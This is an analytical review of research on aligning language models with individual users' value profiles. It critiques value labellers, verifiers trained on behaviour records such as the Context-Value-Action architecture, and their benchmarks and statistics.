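Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, bring the individual into the calculation. Their labeller is a language model with a prompt asking it to grade each of the 19 values in the later version of Schwartz's theory. The relevance r is 1 if a value is central or clearly implied, 0.5 if the signal is partial, and 0 if there is none. The importance u is the user's relative score on a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, so it is negative for any value below the user's own average. The score for each value is the product:

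s = u × r

The program picks the two values with the highest scores and tells the acting model that this person strongly values them. It also names up to two relevant values with negative importance as lower priorities. If every r is 0, as for a purely factual question, the program leaves the response unchanged.

Here are invented figures for the tired office worker, who asks whether to join her friends at the bar or go home to sleep:

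| Value | Importance u | Relevance r | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction in action | +1.0 | 0.5 | +0.50 |
| Personal security | +0.4 | 1 | +0.40 |
| Achievement | +0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedonism | −0.6 | 1 | −0.60 |

The acting model receives the information that she strongly values self-direction and personal security, and that hedonism is a lower priority. Achievement generally matters more to her than personal security, but it is left out because it is irrelevant to the question.

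Suppose a colleague asks the same question and has the same scores, except that her importance for personal security is −0.2. Self-direction still comes first with 0.50, but personal security now scores −0.20. Every irrelevant value scores 0, so they all tie for second place. The one chosen might even be the value she cares about least, because multiplying by zero erases her importance score for it. If tradition is chosen, the acting model is told that she strongly values tradition, which is untrue and irrelevant to her question.

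This happens whenever fewer than two of the relevant values are above the user's own average. The formula, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh define it, doesn't prevent this, although their description of the prompt refers to choosing among "scenario-relevant values", which suggests that the program drops irrelevant ones first. Even if it does, personal security would rank second, and the acting model would be told that the colleague strongly values something she rates below average. A better rule would accept only relevant values with positive scores, and name one or none when fewer than two qualify.

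The formula also limits how far a situation can change the order of a person's values. A value below the user's average can't overtake a relevant one above the average, and greater relevance only lowers its score further. Among values above the average, going from partial to full relevance doubles the score, so a fully relevant value overtakes a partly relevant one only if it is more than half as important. The formula is therefore better at identifying which of a person's usual priorities apply than at representing temporary changes in them. For example, it can't easily represent the tired worker who puts hedonism first for one evening if she usually ranks pleasure low.

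In one of the paper's examples, a user has been offered a funded six-month residency but helps three older neighbours get their medication and feeds a sister's newborn twins in the evenings. The user's profile puts achievement and self-direction high and caring at about the average, so caring scores close to zero however relevant it is. The model advised staying at home when it had no profile, but taking the residency when it was given achievement and self-direction as targets. That advice fits the profile, but whether it is good also depends on the neighbours, whose interests the formula leaves out.

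### Does selecting values improve the response?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh used language models to write and check 1,501 scenarios, each of which sets two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle against each other. Most of these were for training. The main test used 132 held-out scenarios, one for each pair of values, and 152 real value profiles. The researchers chose these profiles from a representative sample of 959 Americans to be as different from one another as possible. They paired every scenario with every profile, giving 20,064 responses for each method of personalisation.

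The acting model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The researchers used rank correlation to compare the order of these ratings with the order of the values in the user's profile, counting only the values their labeller had marked as relevant. A correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-4o separately judged whether each response's reasoning supported its recommendation.

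| What the acting model received | Rank correlation with the profile | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Only the selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The selected values, plus activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| The selected values, plus added training | 0.52 | 3.41 |

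The last two methods change how the network itself works. Activation steering adds a direction associated with each selected value to the numbers inside the network as it writes. The added training gives each value a small set of extra weights, trained on preference pairs in which the preferred response strongly expresses that value. Both methods bring the response closer to the profile, but they weaken its logic more than the prompt alone does.

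Giving the model only the selected values worked better on both measures than giving it all 19. Rank correlation also rose with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 0.21 with the full profile to 0.35 with the selected values, and with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, from 0.40 to 0.54. Demographic details, a common substitute for individual information, barely helped.

Much of the gain seems to come from naming the lower priorities, which should give way to the user's two leading values. When the researchers removed them from the prompt in a test half the size, leaving only the leading values, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile. This suggests that a model makes better use of a trade-off than of a list of things someone likes. The labeller is still needed, because the program uses its relevance scores to choose both the leading values and the lower priorities.

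The scoring also favours the researchers' method. The labeller determines which values guide the response and which count in the evaluation. If it misses loyalty to a friend, the prompt won't mention loyalty, and the response loses nothing for ignoring it. A model given the full profile might still express loyalty, but would get no credit for it. The prompt also states the top, and often the bottom, of the order that the response has to match.

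The experiment doesn't compare a separate labeller with self-evaluation either. The full-profile prompt told Llama to use the information where relevant, but didn't tell it to list the relevant values first. If Llama could select those values as well as the labeller, the benefit would come from the selection step, and a second model would be unnecessary.

The scenarios also contain a conflict by design, which real requests often don't. In 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, GPT-4o-mini identified 92 that sought personal advice. It found a conflict between central values in a quarter of those (23). Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider this estimate conservative because conflicts can also emerge later in a conversation or in other kinds of task.

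### What people checked

In the first of two human studies, 52 people rated the logic of 299 responses. They gave an average of 4.10 to responses without personalisation, 4.04 to those with selected values, and 3.88 to those with both selected values and added training. The automatic judge ranked the three in the same order but gave the last only 3.41, so the loss of logical quality may be smaller than the main results suggest. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge marks down self-interested recommendations even though its instructions forbid this.

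They also report that the judge agreed with people about twice as well as people agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.21 and people scored 0.10. Both scores are low, so the order of the three averages is more informative than any individual rating.

In the second study, on value expression, 51 people each read ten responses, half with no personalisation and half written with the selected values in the prompt. They rated how strongly each response emphasised three values the labeller had marked as relevant and three it had marked as irrelevant. Their 3,060 ratings correlated at 0.48 with the automatic rater's, which is moderate agreement on a task where trained annotators also agree only moderately.

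People noticed the intended change, but the effect was small. Their average rating for the targeted values rose from 4.44 to 4.62 on the six-point scale (a difference of 0.19 before rounding), while their ratings for other values hardly moved. The study left out the versions with activation steering and added training, so no human ratings of value expression support the highest correlations in the table.

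These ratings give some indirect support for the labeller. Even without personalisation, people saw more emphasis on the relevant values that weren't targets (3.99) than on the irrelevant ones (3.23). But they were rating finished responses, and a response can emphasise a value that the situation doesn't raise. For the accuracy of the labeller itself, Poole and Jahanbakhsh rely on earlier studies, which found that language models matched the consensus of annotators better than individual annotators did. Two of those studies were about social media feeds, and identifying the values a post expresses is a different task from identifying the values a dilemma raises.

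No participant said which values ought to have counted in a scenario. The researchers also told participants to ignore their own values and whether they agreed with the recommendation, so nobody judged whether the advice suited them. The researchers didn't ask what participants would have done, since they say that predicting users' choices is not their goal. The results show that the method can make a response express a person's general priorities more closely, but not that it meets either the descriptive or the normative standard.

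### Labelling actions and responses instead

*ValuePilot* comes closer to the descriptive standard because Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared it with people's choices. They trained a small network to score both a domestic scenario and each possible action on six values: curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. An action's scores range from −1 (strongly contradicts the value) through 0 (neutral or irrelevant) to +1 (strongly serves it). For the tired worker, going to sleep might score +0.9 on energy but −0.3 on intimacy because her friends are at the bar.

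The labels again came from GPT-4, which wrote the scenarios, proposed ten actions for each and scored them. In a separate session, GPT-4 identified the values each scenario and action involved, and the researchers discarded examples where these didn't match the intended values. Four people with backgrounds in AI and psychology reviewed the rest for realism and consistency, leaving 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions. These checks remove obvious errors, but they don't replace having people score the actions independently.

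The network's score for a scenario's values fell within 0.2 of the label 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.6 per cent for the best general language model tested. Luo and colleagues present this as superior recognition of values, but the network also had an advantage in learning how GPT-4 uses the scale, because it had trained on thousands of GPT-4's labels and the other models hadn't.

ValuePilot's formula for combining these scores with a person's priorities is more complicated than Poole and Jahanbakhsh's. Suppose a person's priority for energy is 0.8 after rescaling, and sleep scores 0.9 on energy. The program first calculates how close the two numbers are, as 1 − |0.9 − 0.8| = 0.9. It then takes a weighted average of this and the original score, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.90. Finally, it multiplies the result by a factor based on the scenario and compares every pair of actions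 across the six values, giving more weight to the values the person cares about.

Two features of this calculation are questionable. The closeness term ignores whether an action helps or harms a value, so an action scoring −0.9 on energy gets the same bonus of 0.27 as one scoring +0.9. The scenario factor can only vary between 0.5 and about 0.73, so an irrelevant value keeps more than two-thirds of the weight it would have if it were fully relevant, whereas it drops to zero in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's formula.

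In the human test, 40 people rated how important each of the six values was to them and ranked the possible actions in 11 new scenarios. ValuePilot's first choice matched the participant's 46.1 per cent of the time, against 38.0 per cent for GPT-5, which had seen two participants' profiles and rankings as examples. On a measure of overlap between whole rankings, ValuePilot scored 73.2 per cent and GPT-5 scored 69.2. Removing people's priorities from the calculation cut ValuePilot's overlap to 61.1 per cent, while removing the scenario factor cut it only to 70.0. Importance therefore affected the results much more than relevance did, which is unsurprising because the formula gives relevance so little influence.

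The lead over GPT-5 may be somewhat overstated. Luo and colleagues chose the weight of 0.3 because it gave the best match with human choices, and if those were the choices of the same 40 people, they partly fitted the formula to the data used to test it. The participants also ranked actions on paper just after rating their values, and were told to be guided by those ratings. People who are actually tired and at home may follow their ratings less consistently.

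Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a value verifier that doesn't use separate value labels. It takes a question, sometimes with an image, and classifies the response as good or bad. The verifier helps train a safer general model and has no profile of the user. The developers and their advisers set its normative standard, under which a good response conforms to the desired values and, if the request is malicious, steers the conversation somewhere constructive.

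Experts from the humanities and social sciences helped draw up categories covering more than 70 kinds of value-related scenario. GPT-4o then wrote detailed conflicts within these categories. The lab constructed several answers to each question, and models and human reviewers cut 140,000 candidates to 80,000. The lab's description of this step omits the number of reviewers and how often they agreed. The verifier was right 93.5 per cent of the time on the lab's own test set and 84.6 per cent on public benchmarks. The benchmark result is the better guide to how it would perform on material from elsewhere.

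A single verdict is convenient for training but reveals little about which values were at stake. The verifier can write out its reasoning, but it doesn't give each value a score that a developer could adjust. The lab does use something like relevance at a coarser level. While SafeWork-R1 writes, a small gating module assigns weights to safety, values and knowledge based on the prompt. For a dangerous request, safety might get a weight of 0.8. Other models score possible continuations on these three dimensions, and the program picks the continuation with the highest weighted total.

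This procedure raised the safety score from 77.1 with ordinary generation to 93.8, and the value score from 96.2 to 97.5, according to Shanghai AI Lab's own verifiers. The lab didn't compare it with a version that uses the same weights for every prompt, so the results don't show whether adjusting the weights to context caused the improvement.

### Finding out which part went wrong

A separate labeller is most useful when an agent makes a mistake. If an assistant sends the exhausted worker to the gym, a developer can check the relevance scores, the profile and the two selected values in turn. If the labeller wrongly gave hedonism a 0, it needs a better definition or more examples. If the relevance scores look right but the profile is out of date, the worker can answer the questionnaire again. With self-evaluation that returns one number per action, the developer can't tell these errors apart.

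If both inputs are right, the fault lies with the acting model. For example, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that responses matched the profile less well for users who put values such as power and achievement first, even when the prompt contained the right values. They suspect that the model's default preference for cautious, considerate advice is the cause. Changing the labeller wouldn't fix that, but training the acting model further might.

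Developers can also test a labeller before it affects anyone, by asking people which values are relevant in some situations and comparing their answers with the labeller's. Kaleido's correlations of around 0.3 came from a test like this, and they can help a developer decide how far to trust its scores. The same labeller can serve several acting models, so developers can replace one of those models without building a new labeller. If a user says that tonight isn't about self-discipline, the assistant can set that value to zero.

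These advantages depend on the quality of the labels, and a separate model isn't necessarily independent. GPT-4 produced the labels for both Kaleido and ValuePilot, GPT-4o wrote the conflicts for SafeWork-R1's verifier, and OpenAI models annotated Poole and Jahanbakhsh's scenarios. If these models share a blind spot, passing the judgement from one to another won't expose it. The labeller may also lack context that the acting model has, such as the worker's hospital appointment.

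### When one situation raises different values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh raise a more basic objection to their own method. They use one labeller for everybody and let only the importance of each value vary from person to person, but the same situation may raise different values for different people. An invitation to the bar raises pleasure and friendship for most of the office worker's colleagues. It also raises tradition for a colleague whose religion forbids alcohol, and personal security for one who has recently stopped drinking.

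Multiplication can't fix this. If the shared labeller gives tradition a relevance of 0, the score is 0 even for someone who cares about tradition more than anything else. The questionnaire records how much they care, which would have revealed the problem, but multiplying by 0 discards that information. A relevance of 0.5 would be enough to let tradition back in, so the labeller should probably err on the side of including values and use the profile to rank them, although this would bring back some of the clutter that made the full profile less effective.

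The researchers propose that future work should personalise relevance as well. The simplest way would be to give the labeller the user's history and circumstances. It could then recognise that this person doesn't drink, but its scores would depend on the user as well as the situation, so a developer would find it harder to tell which of the two the labeller had misjudged. Asking the user which values the invitation raises would avoid some of the guesswork, but the user would have to answer a question before every piece of advice. A verifier that learns from records of what people did needs no explicit relevance scores, so it could pick up differences between users without anyone labelling them.

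## The case for a verifier trained on what people did

A behaviour-trained verifier learns from many people's records which actions tend to go with which contexts and value profiles. Zhang and colleagues built the main example, the Context-Value-Action architecture, and published it in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They want to simulate particular people faithfully. Under this descriptive standard, an agent given someone's history, value profile and present situation should write the review that this person would have written, or go where they would have gone.

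### The trouble with a model marking its own work

The main objection to self-evaluation is that a model repeats its own mistakes when it judges. The same objection applies to much research on simulated people, in which a language model decides whether a response suits the character. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a judge that shares the acting model's biases and so rates an overly aggressive reply as a good portrayal of an irritable person.

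In their formulation, the agent should choose an action A with probability P(A | C, V), which is how likely this person, with values V, is to do A in context C. They argue that in practice the model replaces V with a simplified version, V′, and chooses from P(A | C, V′) instead. Any check the model makes of its own choice also uses V′.

The more the two models, or the two uses of one model, share biases, the more serious this problem is. Text written by real irritable people is a useful reference regardless, because it doesn't depend on any model's idea of irritability. A developer can use it to train a judge as well as to test one.

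The architecture's outline comes from a 1974 model in environmental psychology, in which a stimulus affects a person's inner state and that state produces a response. Here the context is the stimulus, the activated values are the inner state, and the action is the response. A generator model proposes actions, and the verifier represents the step from context to activated values.

### A generator trained on real behaviour

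The generator is Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Its training has two stages, each a single pass through the data.

The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning. For Yelp, the model receives the context for a review and learns to produce the text and star rating the user gave. For Foursquare, an app where people check in at places they visit, the prompt contains the user's past diaries, the day's movements and the time. The model learns to produce the next place and how long the user stayed there.

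The second stage uses preference pairs. The fine-tuned model writes ten responses to the same prompt, at a setting random enough to make them differ. A program compares each one with what the person really wrote or did, then takes the most similar as the preferred response and the least similar as the rejected one. The researchers train the model on these pairs with a method called direct preference optimisation. They add a second preference term and keep the original fine-tuning objective, so the total loss (the quantity that training reduces) is:

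L = 1.0 × L_DPO + 0.2 × L_BCO + 1.2 × L_SFT

L_DPO and L_BCO are the preference terms, which widen the gap between paired responses generated by the model. L_SFT still rewards the model for reproducing the real response, which encourages it to stay close to real text.

The selection rule rejects whichever of the ten responses least resembles the real text. It doesn't directly measure nuance or caricature, although Zhang and colleagues describe the pairs as favouring nuanced expressions of value over caricatures. The rejected response will often be a caricature, since most people aren't caricatures, but that depends on how the program measures resemblance.

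### How the context reaches the score

When the finished agent has to act, it works as follows:

1. The generator reads the context and the value profile and produces several candidate actions.
2. One network turns the context and each candidate into embeddings, and another does the same for the value profile.
3. The context determines how much weight each value in the profile receives, and the verifier blends the value embeddings in those proportions.
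4. A small network takes the blend and one candidate's embedding, and returns a consistency score for that candidate.
5. The program picks the candidate with the highest score.

The third step uses cross-attention, a standard component of language models. The verifier compares the context's embedding with the embedding of each value, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average. In an invented example, hedonism might get a weight of 0.5 and self-direction 0.1 after the office worker's day of debugging, with the other eight values sharing the remaining 0.4. On a free Saturday morning, the weights for hedonism and self-direction might be swapped, so one fixed profile can produce different blends.

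Unlike Poole and Jahanbakhsh's formula, which multiplies importance by relevance, the verifier can let a value that someone usually ranks low come first for an evening. If the records contain many people who rank pleasure low and still choose the bar after a hard week, the verifier can learn that pattern. The context also includes the person's history, so two colleagues who receive the same invitation can end up with different weights. In principle, this answers the objection that one situation may activate different values for different people.

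As Zhang and colleagues describe the design, however, the verifier can't reject a reply for being off topic, because the last network receives the blended values and the candidate but not the context itself. A candidate therefore gets the same score in any two contexts that produce the same blend. Suppose the worker is replying to one Reddit thread about weekends and another about software, and both produce the same blend. A comment about hiking would score equally well in each, so the generator has to keep replies on topic.

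Using a separately trained verifier to choose among candidates is common outside research on values. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) applies this method to embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. Its verifier takes the instruction, the earlier actions and the current observation as input, and writes out its reasoning before giving a yes or no on each candidate. The agent repeats this several times per candidate, averages the verdicts and takes the action with the highest average. Because the verifier uses the current observation, it isn't confined to a blend of values. But it judges whether an action helps to complete an instruction, which is a clearer question than whether a certain person would take that action.

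### Training the verifier on pairs

The verifier learns from the generator's own attempts. For each context, the tuned generator produces five candidates, and a program ranks them by linguistic similarity to what the person really wrote or did. The top one is the preferred action and the bottom one is the rejected action. Training then minimises:

loss = −log σ(s_preferred − s_rejected)

Here s is the verifier's score, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result can serve as the verifier's estimate of the probability that the preferred action is better.

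Suppose the office worker really did go home, but the verifier at first scores the preferred candidate, about going to bed, at 0.2 and the rejected one, about the gym, at 0.8. The difference is −0.6, σ(−0.6) is 0.35, and the loss is 1.04. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, and the scores might later be 1.5 and 0.1. The difference is then 1.4, σ(1.4) is 0.80, and the loss is 0.22. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69. Training pushes the two scores apart with a strength proportional to 1 − σ, which falls from 0.65 to 0.20 in this example, so training concentrates on the pairs that the verifier still gets wrong.

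The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both would leave it unchanged, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning on its own. A developer can't use it to tell whether all the candidates are bad, or whether this choice was more certain than yesterday's. Even comparing scores within one context can be hard. *Mid-Harness* (2026), which compares ways to verify the actions of agents that work in a computer terminal, points out that separate scores have to put actions with different purposes on one scale. An action can look reasonable by itself even when another candidate would be more useful. Training on pairs should reduce this problem because it fits the scores relative to each other, but the finished verifier still scores each candidate without access to the others.

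Zhang and colleagues refer readers to their evaluation for details of the linguistic measures. The measures used there cover text length, sentence length, variety of vocabulary, and the number of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but none of them measures meaning.

Suppose the worker really posted "Too tired tonight, went home and slept." One candidate is "Too wired tonight, went out and danced." Another is "I was exhausted after debugging all day, so I skipped the bar and got an early night." The first has the same number of words as the real comment and a similar mix of nouns and verbs. The second is more than twice as long and repeats a word. By these measures the first is closer, although it reports the opposite choice and arguably serves the opposite values. The verifier would then learn to prefer it for a tired person with her profile.

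Over thousands of pairs, some of these errors should cancel out, since there is no reason to expect the wrong choice always to be in the right style. But people have consistent styles, and a verifier can reduce its loss by learning them. Someone who values tradition may write longer sentences than someone who values stimulation, and a verifier that had learned only this difference would still appear to recognize both values.

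It is also unclear how linguistic similarity works for Foursquare, where each action consists of a place and a number of hours. For example, "coffee shop" is closer in wording to "gift shop" than to "café".

### CVABench

Zhang and colleagues train and test the architecture on CVABench, a benchmark they built from three public collections of behaviour.

| Source | Users | Records | Records per user | What the agent predicts |
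|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 4,924 | 54,000 | 11 | A review and star rating |
| Reddit | 5,640 | 155,000 | 27 | A comment in a conversation |
| Foursquare | 5,007 | 871,000 | 174 | The next place and length of stay |

Four-fifths of the 1.1 million records are Foursquare check-ins, which show where people went but not why. An automatic tool inferred the value profiles from text, and no user filled in Schwartz's questionnaire.

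The researchers kept all data from 10 per cent of the 15,571 users out of training. This is a stricter test than holding out some records from every user, because the models can't memorise these users' habits. They have to apply what they learned from other people to each new user's history and profile.

No user appears in more than one of the three collections. Zhang and colleagues arranged this to protect privacy, so that nobody can combine a person's reviews, comments and movements into a fuller portrait. As a result, CVABench can't test one of the main claims about values, that they hold across very different kinds of situations. For example, it has no data on whether a profile inferred from someone's Reddit comments helps predict where they eat.

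### What the verifier adds

The table compares the full architecture with the trained generator without a verifier. It also gives the best result from any prompted agent on each measure. The prompted agents used GPT-4o-mini, and some evaluated their own candidates over several rounds.

| Measure | Best prompted agent | Trained generator | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: star rating, accuracy | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
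| Yelp: sentiment of review, accuracy | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Reddit: sentiment of comment, accuracy | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Foursquare: type of next place, accuracy | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Foursquare: error in length of stay (lower is better) | 2.87 | 2.96 | 2.77 |

The verifier improves every measure. The largest gain is in predicting the type of place people go to next, where accuracy rises from 0.23 to 0.32. The gains on Yelp are 0.04 for ratings and 0.03 for sentiment, and the gain on Reddit is only 0.01.

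Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error. The held-out Yelp users account for about 5,400 records, and if the test used all of them, chance would typically move each accuracy by less than 0.01. Therefore, the improvement in ratings is probably real, but the improvement on Reddit could be noise.

The error in length of stay is reported as a mean squared error. The researchers give the unit as minutes, but their prompt asks for hours, which make more sense. If the unit is hours, the typical error falls from about 1.72 hours to 1.66, a drop of less than four minutes.

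Most of the improvement on Yelp comes from fine-tuning. Before any training, Qwen got 22 per cent of the ratings right, barely better than picking one of the five at random. Fine-tuning raised this to 43 per cent. The preference pairs added nothing, and the verifier raised it to 47 per cent. The sentiment score rose from 0.29 to 0.33 with fine-tuning, did not change with the preference pairs, and rose to 0.36 with the verifier.

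Yelp's ratings also skew high, which makes 0.43 less impressive than it looks. *Yelp Review Rating Prediction* (2020) found that 41 per cent of about 5.06 million restaurant reviews gave five stars. A program that always guessed five would therefore score 0.41 on those reviews without any information about the user. *Yelp Dataset Challenge* (2016), which Zhang and colleagues cite as their source, shows a similar skew, with about 66 per cent of restaurant reviews giving at least four stars. The ratings in CVABench may be distributed differently. If they aren't, the trained generator hardly beats a constant guess of five, and most of the improvement over that guess comes from the verifier. That would favour the verifier, though 0.47 would still be a modest result for a system that reads a person's history and values.

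The sentiment scores are harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't report how many sentiment categories they used. Random guessing would score 0.33 with three categories and 0.20 with five. The verifier also scored lower on sentiment than the best of the prompted agents, which scored 0.38. None of the prompted agents had been trained on Yelp.

The two right-hand columns may not share a generator. The trained generator's figures are identical to those of a baseline that, according to the paper's appendix, learned to map contexts to actions without using value labels, whereas the full architecture's generator did use them. If the two generators differ, part of the 0.04 may come from giving the generator the value profile rather than from the verifier.

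Even if the generator is the same, the comparison doesn't isolate the role of values. With the verifier, the agent both chooses from several candidates and uses the person's values to choose. Picking the most common star rating among several samples might also beat a single sample, because it reduces randomness. A verifier trained on the same pairs without value profiles might do as well by recognising realistic reviews. The most revealing test would be to have the verifier score each person's candidates against someone else's values. If accuracy stayed at 0.47, the values would be contributing nothing. Zhang and colleagues report none of these comparisons.

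When the researchers varied the number of rounds of selection, accuracy on sentiment rose at first and levelled off after four rounds. They compare this to how people make decisions, weighing a few options rather than searching exhaustively. A simpler explanation is that the verifier is imperfect. Each extra candidate may be a better action, but it may also be one that the verifier overrates, and eventually these errors offset the gains.

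The prompted agents are a weak comparison by late 2026 because they used GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, several generations of models ago. A current model might do much better with the same prompts, especially on Foursquare, where the prompted agents got at most 5 per cent of places right. They may have failed partly because they didn't know Foursquare's category names, which fine-tuning teaches. But newer models are not necessarily better at imitating people. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and a very large Qwen model were not much better at passing for a specific user than a small untrained model. Both wrote long, hedged replies, like an assistant's.

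No independent replication or published critique of the architecture was known by late 2026, so the only known support for these figures is its developers' own tests.

### Matching a person's words or matching the person

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated users on real replies. It bears directly on the choice of linguistic similarity because it argues that imitating wording is the wrong target. A person might express disagreement with a sarcastic "well, what a promising start" one day and a blunt "bad idea" another, taking the same position in words that have little in common.

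Their simulator learns to describe a user's state before it replies, covering the user's beliefs, goals, emotions, values, stance and communication style. Wu and colleagues separate values from stance because someone who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real. In training, a language model scores each description by how consistent it is with the user's real reply, and the simulator learns to produce descriptions that score well.

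Models that learned by imitating the real replies did worst in their tests. They reproduced people's tone well but often took the opposite side, as in the example about dancing. Across six collections, HumanLM scored 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with the real replies, which is a clear improvement on the untrained model's 9.5 but also shows how hard the task is. In another test, 111 people wrote their own reply to a Reddit post and compared it with replies from three simulators. HumanLM's reply was the closest for 41.4 per cent of them, against 30.6 and 27.9 per cent for the other two.

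On Reddit posts about personal problems, the user's goal and stance were more informative parts of the description than their values. Getting the goal and stance right correlated most strongly with getting the whole reply right. A verifier that receives only a blend of values may lack the information that best predicts what someone will say.

HumanLM assesses meaning with a language model judge, the kind of judge Zhang and colleagues set out to avoid. Counting words and verbs keeps GPT-4o-mini's stereotypes out of the score, but it can't distinguish going home from going dancing. A language model judge can, and it may be less prone to stereotype when it has the real reply to compare with than when it has only a character description.

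Wang and colleagues doubt that any single reply should be the target. A person could have said many different things in the same situation, so a candidate reply can differ from the recorded one and still be in character. The verifier's training treats such a candidate as a mistake whenever it is the least similar of the five to the recorded reply. Wang and colleagues' alternative is based on the Turing test. A judge model receives the user's history, the real reply and a simulated one, and assesses which reply the user wrote. The simulator earns a reward when its reply is hard to tell apart from the real one.

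They compared this with a reward for matching the content of the real reply. According to an automatic judge, the content reward did not make replies significantly harder to distinguish from the user's own than fine-tuning alone did. They also asked 360 people to pick the real reply from each pair. The table shows how often people picked the simulated one, so 50 per cent means they couldn't tell the difference.

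| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for matching content | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for being indistinguishable | 57% | 50% |

In chatbot conversations, the new reward did significantly better than both alternatives. On Reddit, matching the content worked as well as the new reward, and both did better than fine-tuning, though Wang and colleagues caution that people found the Reddit comments much harder to judge. The evidence that similarity is a bad target in general is therefore mixed. These results also concern similarity of content, and the length and vocabulary measures that Zhang and colleagues use are a cruder substitute for the person than content is.

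*MUSE* (2026), a simulator of Chinese-speaking users, includes a model that takes the same kinds of input as the Context-Value-Action verifier: a profile, a context and a candidate. The model scores whether the candidate sounds human, fits the profile and follows from the conversation so far. The third score covers off-topic replies, which the Context-Value-Action verifier can't catch. *MUSE* uses the scores to train the simulator, not to choose among its replies, but a developer could adapt the criteria for that purpose.

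### Accurate imitation and appropriate values

Zhang and colleagues validate the Context-Value-Action architecture against behaviour, measuring how often it correctly predicts a rating, a sentiment or a place. The tests involved no human raters, so nobody judged whether the values it activated were appropriate for the situation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did ask people which values ValuePlanner's behaviour seemed to serve. Without such a check, the architecture can predict an action correctly and still be wrong about why the person did it. A four-star review may come from someone who enjoyed the food or from someone who didn't want to upset the owner.

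This may not matter much for a simulation, since a simulated town is useful if its residents go to the right places, even for the wrong reasons. It matters more if a developer puts the verifier into an assistant. The records include what people did under pressure, out of habit or by mistake, and training treats all of it as correct. An assistant that relied on a perfect predictor of the office worker's behavior would therefore recommend the evenings at the bar that her colleagues pressure her into.

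## Does a model's own reasoning about values improve how it acts?

Zhang and colleagues trained a verifier because they think that prompting a model to reason about values makes its behaviour less like a person's, and that more rounds of reasoning increase the difference. They support this view with two experiments, one on a single tired worker and one on a simulated population.

### The tired worker

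GPT-4o nearly always chose the gym for the office worker. Even with her hedonism at 0.6 and her self-direction at 0.9, it did so in 93 per cent of runs. Its explanation of one of these choices, with hedonism at 0.4, mentions her tiredness, her foggy head and the junk food, and treats all of them as reasons to exercise. According to the explanation, a workout will restore her sense of control and help her sleep, and the burger has already given her pleasure. GPT-4o used the context to justify the value with the highest score.

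This is weak evidence about self-evaluation, because each run consisted of one prompt and one choice, without any rounds of the model scoring alternatives. The profile also contained only two values, and self-direction was always at least 0.3 higher than hedonism. A model that treated the numbers as role-play instructions had good reason to favour self-direction every time.

Even if the gym is the best single guess, choosing it 93 per cent of the time may be too often. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with her profile would go to the gym after such a day and the rest would go home. An agent that always chooses the gym is right about 60 per cent of them. An agent that chooses it at random 60 per cent of the time reproduces the mix, but is right about only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Zhang and colleagues want their agents both to predict individuals and to simulate the group, and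 these aims can conflict.

### The simulated population

In the second experiment, GPT-4o-mini simulated users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare, with up to eight rounds of self-evaluation before each action. An automatic tool then inferred how strongly each simulated user supported each of Schwartz's ten values, from −1 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), and the researchers compared these scores with those of the real users.

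They looked for two failures. Polarisation means that simulated people's value scores move further towards the extremes than those of the real people they imitate. Loss of variety means that the scores are less spread out. With no self-evaluation, the average spread was 107 per cent of the human spread, and with eight rounds it was 51 per cent. The results for single values are less tidy:

| Value | Spread with no rounds (% of human) | Spread with eight rounds (% of human) |
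|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 71 | 70 |
| Stimulation | 70 | 19 |
| Hedonism | 33 | 15 |
| Achievement | 139 | 24 |
| Power | 41 | 9 |
| Security | 219 | 125 |
| Conformity | 152 | 126 |
| Tradition | 132 | 115 |
| Benevolence | 87 | 1 |
| Universalism | 128 | 5 |

The averages combine errors in opposite directions. After eight rounds, the simulated users hardly differed from one another in benevolence, but they differed more than real people do in conformity, tradition and security, the three conservation values. The agents without self-evaluation weren't close to real people either, since their 107 per cent is an average of figures ranging from 33 to 219 per cent.

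A fairer summary averages the sizes of the errors, ignoring their direction. By this measure, the agents' spread differed from the human spread by an average of 47 percentage points with no rounds of self-evaluation and 62 with eight. Self-evaluation still made the simulation worse, but by much less than one would infer from the fall from 107 to 51.

The percentages are also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues label them in one table as standard deviations (how far scores typically lie from the average), but their main results report the same figures as differences in variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If they are variances, the standard deviation after eight rounds was 71 per cent of the human one, not 51 per cent.

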